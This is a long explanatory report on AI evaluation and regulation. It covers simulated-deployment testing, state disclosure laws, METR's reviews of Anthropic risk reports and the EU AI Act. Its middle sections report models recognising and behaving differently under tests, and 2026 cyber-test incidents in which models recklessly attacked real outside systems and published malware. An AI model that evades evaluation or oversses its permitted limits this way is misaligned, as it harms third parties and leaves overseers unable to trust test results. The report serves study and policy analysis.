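Williams and colleagues measured the gap between testing and use with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a forthcoming OpenAI model write the next reply, and used graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, but made the other comparisons retrospectively.

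They also checked OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a problem changed by at least half from one model to the next, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. The simulated conversations did so in 92% of the same cases. The older tests are mainly meant to put a model under stress, and they were never a random sample of ordinary use.

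The new method has its own weaknesses. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall, partly because many rates hardly changed. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents. Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

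Part of the gap may come from models recognising tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its own work, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" revealed that these were tests. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends. In those tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning dealt with how someone was checking or grading it in 62 to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real traffic.

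Other companies' models have this ability too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model might not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. The scores also depend on which real conversations are used, since some models write in a style that seems less test-like to every model judging it.

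Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is not a reliable way to tell whether the model recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones. Yet at least 94% of the models' answers to a test of honesty contained no sign that the models had recognised it. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

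Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, altered models' internal activity to make them treat harmful requests less like tests. Qwen3 then carried out 42% of the requests instead of 20%, which suggests that an ordinary test would understate its risk. Another model, QwQ, carried out fewer, falling from 36% to 29%. It had sometimes complied because it assumed that the exercise was hypothetical. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model was sometimes more likely to misbehave.

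Other results suggest a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning and found that the answers changed little or not at all. This is compatible with the larger effects found elsewhere, because a model may still recognize a test after such a remark is deleted. There is good evidence that models can recognize tests, but much less agreement on how much this distorts the results. The size and even the direction of the effect vary by model, so an evaluator can't correct for it with one standard adjustment.

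### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. It was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic uses on its public products, as is normal in such tests.

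In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped after identifying the system as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

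Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called OpenAI's Hugging Face breach more a story about containment than about an attacker, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first report the day after it came out (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). The case for this view is good. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's runs with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

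By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

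A later experiment helps to separate the two causes. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each of eight models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Since the scenario was the same, the differences must come largely from the models. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm also said, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way.

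The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. The set-up error therefore explains how the models in Anthropic's four incidents reached outside systems, but not why they attacked them or why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its successor. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though the company has given the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently.

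The incidents support both sides of the dispute over model safety. Mythos 5's recklessness was a property of the model. But Anthropic's pre-release audit had not revealed anything this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The public product also differed from the tested model. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

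Anthropic had an earlier chance to notice the problem. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked it. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now says removing the tasks was a mistake.

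## What do published policies change?

Anthropic decided which version of Mythos 5 to release, largely under rules it had written itself. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for, what protections they will add if they find them, and who in the company decides. Unless a law makes a framework binding, outsiders can't force the developer to follow it. A company that breaks its framework may lose staff, customers or goodwill, and a consumer-protection agency might treat the broken public promise as deception. But the company can also rewrite the framework. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic did so in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he says abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Chief executive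 Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Developers also write rules for their customers and their models. A usage policy bans certain uses, such as creating malware, and the developer enforces it by blocking requests or closing accounts. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. If a model breaks these rules, OpenAI can only treat the breach as a fault and try to correct it, because a model can't be disciplined.

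Employers, universities and journals have AI policies too, which they enforce against the people under their authority. A bank can dismiss an employee, a university can fail a student, and a journal can reject or retract a paper.

All of these documents take less work than testing a model or watching every run. A bank can write one rule against sending customer data outside the company and apply it to its whole staff. Employees can then see in advance what the bank expects, and the bank has a standard to hold them to afterwards. Whether a policy achieves more than this depends on whether anyone can check compliance and whether the wording settles the cases that come up.

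### What the state disclosure laws add

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law also requires risk disclosures and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers, according to a summary by the policy group Center Forward (2026). It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

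A company of that size must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the dangers of using its models internally. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company has 30 days to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

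Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The maximum fine for that company under the EU AI Act would be at least fifteen times as large.

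The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's account of break-ins by its models in 2026 describes recklessness rather than deception and reports no injuries. These break-ins may well have fallen outside the duty to report, although they were among the most serious incidents that any developer disclosed that year.

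In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) ask California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Because companies know most about the technology, the law lets them design their own precautions and relies on them to publish the evidence, while giving public bodies more power to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues add that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, so the group knows the law from within both government and industry but is not fully independent.

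New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model with a shorter deadline and larger fines. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

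None of these laws requires a developer to reach a particular level of safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This made the laws relatively easy to pass and to obey. They still affect companies that already had a framework, because ignoring it now carries legal risk.

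But the same legal risk gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for California's SB 53. Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei again cites flexibility in defence, though he also points out that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. If a law enforces whatever a company writes, the regulator needs some way to reject an empty framework, or the law will favour companies that commit to the least.

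Congress could also override the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so much state law.

### Covering companies instead of models

SB 53 assigns its main duties according to a property of the model, its training computation, and a property of the company, its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use only a property of the company, and they prefer annual spending on AI research or computing to revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape SB 53's main duties, but a rule based on spending would cover it.

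A company's total spending is easier to define than the computation used to develop one model, and a rule based on spending would still work when techniques change in ways that make computation thresholds unreliable. Small companies would also not have to work out whether a particular model falls within the law.

The proposal also shifts regulators' attention from individual models to the company that develops them. Some dangers have little to do with any finished model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention an employee who sabotages a safety-critical internal system, and the handling of secret algorithms that would help a rival or a foreign state. Other dangers would probably emerge during training, when the developer has trouble judging what the model can do. A rule that applies to the company already covers that period, whereas a rule triggered by a dangerous ability takes effect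 only after someone has found that ability. Financial and insurance regulators also supervise companies, because the products change too quickly for lawmakers to list.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be and would keep some rules for models and uses. Ball has since joined OpenAI, a company that such a law would cover.

If training becomes much cheaper, a small company that spends less than the threshold could build a dangerous model. The more efficient designs that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite against computation thresholds would also undermine a fixed spending threshold. For now, the high cost of frontier systems limits the problem. A legislature could also lower the threshold as costs fall, but the law would then cover more companies.

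Released weights are harder to regulate. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model may cost very little. A company-based law can impose duties on the original developer before it publishes the weights, but in practice it cannot impose them on everyone who modifies the weights later. If the original developer is a Chinese company with no business in the United States, an American law may not reach anyone. A computation threshold has nearly the same gap, because a small amount of extra training adds little to the total and a state cannot easily find whoever does it.

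### What reviewers found behind a risk report

The state laws rely on companies to describe their own risks accurately. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the risks from its models, including misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The part on misalignment rests on a chain of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Later claims are that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably limit much of the remaining damage.

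The evaluation group METR checked this argument against Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

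METR agreed with the report's reassuring conclusion mainly because the model had limited ability to act covertly, which may not be true of later models. If Anthropic's next model is much better at acting covertly, only the evidence that METR thought weak will remain. A later report could then reach the same conclusion in the same words but deserve much less trust.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader could not have discovered this from what was published.

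METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators instead see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

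An early assessment under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

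That judgement differed from the company's. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, which the company had updated since its previous risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, relays the figures from METR's work. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate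 was to two and how uncertain the company was.

Outside review can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in that review.

Voluntary reports sometimes contain damaging admissions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, notes that Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it did not have to reveal, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, and that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left these out, so their inclusion is some reason to believe the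 rest of the report, and also a reason to worry about what a less candid competitor omits.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are discussing audits of such reports before the science can support them. Cotra says that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An auditor can still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or kept its monitoring switched on. METR's finding about the monitoring was closer to this sort of check than to a measurement of alignment, and it is probably the finding a regulator could use most easily.

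### Instructions as policy

A deployer can also put its policy into the system prompt. The bank, for example, could instruct its agent there never to send customer data outside the bank. Some governments have begun to treat system prompts as open to inspection. President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal agencies lets vendors disclose a system prompt as one way to be open about a model's ideological judgements, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers system prompts.

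*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examined whether research supports this approach. The researchers started with 923 records from 2022 to 2025, kept 287 papers, and sorted the papers' claims about what system-level instructions achieve. The claims conflict. Some studies found that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, or that a company can adjust a model's limits without retraining it. Others found that models remained unsafe for some uses despite safety instructions, and that they followed built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values.

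Several parties instruct the same model. The developer sets rules that nobody else can override, the deployer adds its own instructions, and the user may add lasting preferences. They may not see all of one another's instructions. If a bank deploys the model, for example, an answer can conflict with the bank's prompt because of a rule the bank has never read. Providers can also change their instructions at short notice, so the text a regulator inspects in March may not be in use in June.

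A system prompt shows what the deployer intended, which would be useful evidence if the bank had told its agent to do something illegal. But Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" when policymakers assume that a model's behaviour will match its prompt. Their review catalogues claims and does not measure how often models follow prompts. Newer models may also follow them more consistently than those in the papers it covers.

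### Whether a written rule settles the case

A policy can also be hard to apply because it doesn't answer the question people have. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) applied the public rules of 20 Australian universities to 15 invented cases of students using AI. Poudyal classified the 300 combinations with help from an AI agent and checked 201 of the less certain ones by hand.

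None of the 300 was clearly permitted without conditions. Poudyal classed 40% as clearly prohibited, 32.3% as possible breaches, 9% as permitted with conditions and 18.7% as having no supported answer. The results varied widely between cases, as these five show.

| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
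| Used AI to find sources, then verified them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Used an AI outline and said so | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kept one AI-drafted paragraph and said so | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Had AI write most of a first draft and did not say so | 1 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Used an AI outline and said so, though the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The universities had much clearer rules about AI-written text that stays in an essay than about AI help with planning or research. Disclosing AI use often made little difference. For a single AI-drafted paragraph, 14 of the 20 classifications were the same whether or not the student disclosed it, because disclosure doesn't make a forbidden use allowed.

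A short default rule left far fewer cases without an answer. In all 15 cases, the binding policies at Curtin University and RMIT University did not mention generative AI, so the answers depended on the guidance. Curtin's guidance required written permission, and only one case had no answer. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but included no rule for when those requirements didn't address the issue, and ten cases had no answer.

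Careful readers also disagree about how to interpret these rules. A second person classified 75 of the combinations without seeing Poudyal's answers and agreed on 43 of them, or 57.3%. Many of the disagreements were over whether a rule clearly banned something or only might ban it. The percentages are therefore uncertain, and the 20 universities are not a random sample. Students and lecturers face the same uncertainty when they read these documents, and they usually have less time to read them.

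The Australian study covers the content of the rules but not how students behave. For journals, some evidence on behaviour comes from *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, 2025), which analysed 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and most of these policies required authors to disclose their use of AI. Estimated AI use rose sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use.

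Not everyone who disclosed nothing broke a rule. Many authors will not have used AI, and some journals do not ask about help with grammar. The comparison between journals also cannot isolate the effect of a policy, because journals that expected heavy AI use may have adopted one sooner. Still, a disclosure rate of 0.1% is so low that undisclosed use must have been common. Authors who did not disclose their use faced little risk, since editors can rarely prove that AI wrote a passage.

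STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried a rule that doesn't depend on such proof. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

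The committee can see whether a video is missing, but it cannot see whether an author used a chatbot without disclosing it. The video also provides evidence about a particular paper, whereas a general disclosure policy requires the committee to trust every author. It tests whether the author understands the proof, regardless of who found it, so someone who let AI find the whole proof can pass by learning it properly. The committee accepts that. An author could also rehearse a script that AI wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching all of them once would take about 278 hours.

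## How does the law regulate particular uses?

A legislature can impose duties on every organisation that uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing between job applicants, whereas a university's AI policy binds only its own students and staff. Under such a law, a bank might use a language model freely to write its newsletter but face detailed requirements when it uses the same model to help decide who gets a loan.

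The EU AI Act takes this approach to the uses it calls high-risk. Its main requirements for them were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Because the requirements do not apply yet, nobody can measure whether they prevent harm.

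### How a use becomes high-risk

Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One is to be a product covered by product safety law, or a safety component of one, when that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also exempt machinery from most of the Act and require the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law.

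The other way is through Annex III, which the National Law Review summarises as a list of uses that includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Whether a system falls under the list depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that builds a loan-assessment tool on a rented model is therefore both provider and deployer.

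A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if its task is too limited to pose a significant risk. It must do only one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. These exceptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or finances. A provider that decides an exception applies must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask.

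The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out for comment only in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance show which uses of AI in hiring it would and would not classify as high-risk.

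| What the AI tool does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | The scores shape the shortlist, even if recruiters can overrule them |
| Targets job adverts at particular social media users | High-risk | It affects who learns about the vacancy |
| Checks applicants' backgrounds and gives risk scores | High-risk | It profiles people |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
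| Sorts CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
| Flags discriminatory wording in adverts | Not on the list | It does not recruit or select anyone |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Not on the list | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

With a list of purposes, the law can treat these seven jobs differently even if the same language model does them all, but the list has gaps. It does not cover the bank's agent that writes quarterly reports, although that agent could email a customer's record to a stranger. Data protection law would still apply to that leak.

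### What the provider must show

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Paul and Nandy, 2026, *Governance-as-Code*).

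Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems, without an outside assessor, in every listed area except biometrics, which includes face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise, it must bring in an accredited assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses, but it must consider whether enough qualified assessors exist.

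In the self-assessment described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed and developed the system as documented. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark found on many European products, and register the system.

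A CE mark on a hiring tool will usually mean that the company vouches for the tool, not that an official has approved it. An authority can investigate later and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines give companies a reason to be careful, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a fault.

The wording also leaves much to the provider. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without giving a figure, and a language model that writes free text has no single accuracy score. Paul and Nandy argue that every provider has to choose a number, and should state and justify it openly so an auditor can dispute it. The missing European standards should eventually narrow the choice, which is one reason their delay led to the law's postponement.

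Many systems will go unassessed for longer, because the requirements apply to a system put on the market before the deadline only once its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

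Responsibility can also pass to a customer. An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank six applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, and under Article 25 the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties described above. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. Even then, a separate clause requires the new provider and the companies that supply its model or tools to agree in writing on the information and help the new provider needs.

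### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers lighter duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

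Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Any deployer that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, though the 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

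If one company sells a hiring tool to 500 employers, it carries out one conformity assessment for all of them. Each employer then has to train its own overseers, monitor its own results and inform its own applicants. This division makes sense because the seller knows how the tool works, while only the employer knows what happens to the applicants. But an employer that adapts a general chatbot for the same purpose may have to carry out the conformity assessment as well.

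### Rules on uses and rules on conduct

High-risk duties apply because an organisation uses AI for a listed purpose. Under a conduct rule such as discrimination law, an employer that unlawfully rejects women is in breach whether it relied on a language model, a spreadsheet or a manager's judgement.

People often confuse rules on uses of AI with rules on conduct. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies, uses a conduct rule as its main example. It argues that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises an American ban on fake reviews for a similar reason. The Federal Trade Commission pursues the people behind the reviews rather than the model's maker, since a model cannot distinguish a real customer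 who wants help with a review from a spammer.

Under conduct rules, lawmakers do not have to foresee every use of AI, and companies that harm nobody have no extra paperwork. But these rules depend on someone discovering the offence. A job applicant whom a hiring tool has ranked 300th may never learn that the tool exists, and cannot compare how it treats men and women. Discrimination law gives that applicant a right to complain but little evidence to support the complaint. The EU's duties to inform applicants and document the system could supply some of that evidence, so the two kinds of rule can support each other.

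The EU AI Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Criminal law can already punish the person who makes such an image, but the ban also applies to the provider of the software. A provider breaks it by offering a system for that purpose, or by offering one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images.

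A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the forbidden purpose. An advertising agency can therefore edit ordinary photographs with a badly protected image generator without breaking the rule, even though the generator's provider is in breach. By covering providers, the ban tries to prevent harm before anyone uses the system, but lawmakers stated that they did not mean to stop providers from developing the underlying technical ability.

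### The case for regulating uses

A hiring tool does harm when an employer relies on it, and the employer is the one who can change how it is used. AI-Radar's *Regolamentare l'uso dell'AI, non i modelli sottostanti* adds that once a developer releases a model's weights, people can easily copy them, so limits on the model burden companies that obey the law while others evade those limits. A law on uses can instead match the duties to the risk of each deployment. A shopping assistant might only have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, while a system that assesses loan applications would need much stronger controls.

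Regulating how a model is used works well for banks, hospitals and large employers. They have addresses, licences and reputations, and a regulator can inspect them whichever model they run. It does not work for a criminal with a private copy of an open model, because that person will not carry out a conformity assessment. Courts can punish them afterwards for breaking conduct rules if the police find them.

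Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers who want to prevent the worst risks from advanced AI by regulating uses have to identify the dangerous uses beforehand. That is difficult when the same model can do almost any office job and may create kinds of business or research that do not exist yet. A rule can also lock current practices into law and block better ones. The EU list partly avoids the difficulty of identifying dangerous uses because hiring and lending are old activities with known victims. It would be much less useful for predicting what an agent might do in an unlisted activity.

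### Does every user end up with the paperwork?

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that regulating only uses or risks, though it sounds market-friendly, often covers far more activity than regulating the technology. He cites the EU AI Act as an example, in a passage that Ball quoted in Hyperdimensional. Ball and Ramakrishnan later made a similar point about HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the bill's basic framework.

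HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have applied to any AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to things such as jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare or education, or on the terms they got. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide loan applications, but they object that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it also included many small choices along the way.

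Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, the business might have to write an impact assessment before posting it. The same might apply if a language model helped to draft the job description. The business would also have to answer technical questions that experts find hard, and might decide not to use AI at all. Larger companies might leave every decision about AI to senior managers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would slow the spread of useful ideas, because employees often discover the best uses of a new technology by experimenting.

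The business in the example might have had no obligations under the bill, which by their own account exempted companies that the Small Business Administration counts as small. The objection still holds for a supermarket chain or a regional hospital, which would hire often and have no AI researchers.

EU law shows that the worry about job adverts is realistic, but also that careful drafting can reduce the burden. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording of the high-risk list, which names targeted job adverts. However, the provider of the advertising system is responsible for the conformity assessment, not a shop that buys one advert. The shop has duties only if it counts as a deployer, meaning that it uses the system under its own authority, and buying an advert does not obviously meet that test. The exemptions for tools such as interview schedulers also exclude many of the harmless uses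 that HB 1709 might have covered.

Providers might cut some of the cost by automating their checks. Paul and Nandy turned the Act's requirements into 43 automated tests that run before and after each deployment. They tried the tests on an advisory chatbot and a content generator, and report that the tests reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. However, they were evaluating their own tests on only two systems, and they measured agreement with an auditor rather than whether the chatbot treated customers well.

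Mowshowitz objects to more than the paperwork that comes with rules on uses. In the passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he predicts that "the natural end result is universal surveillance".

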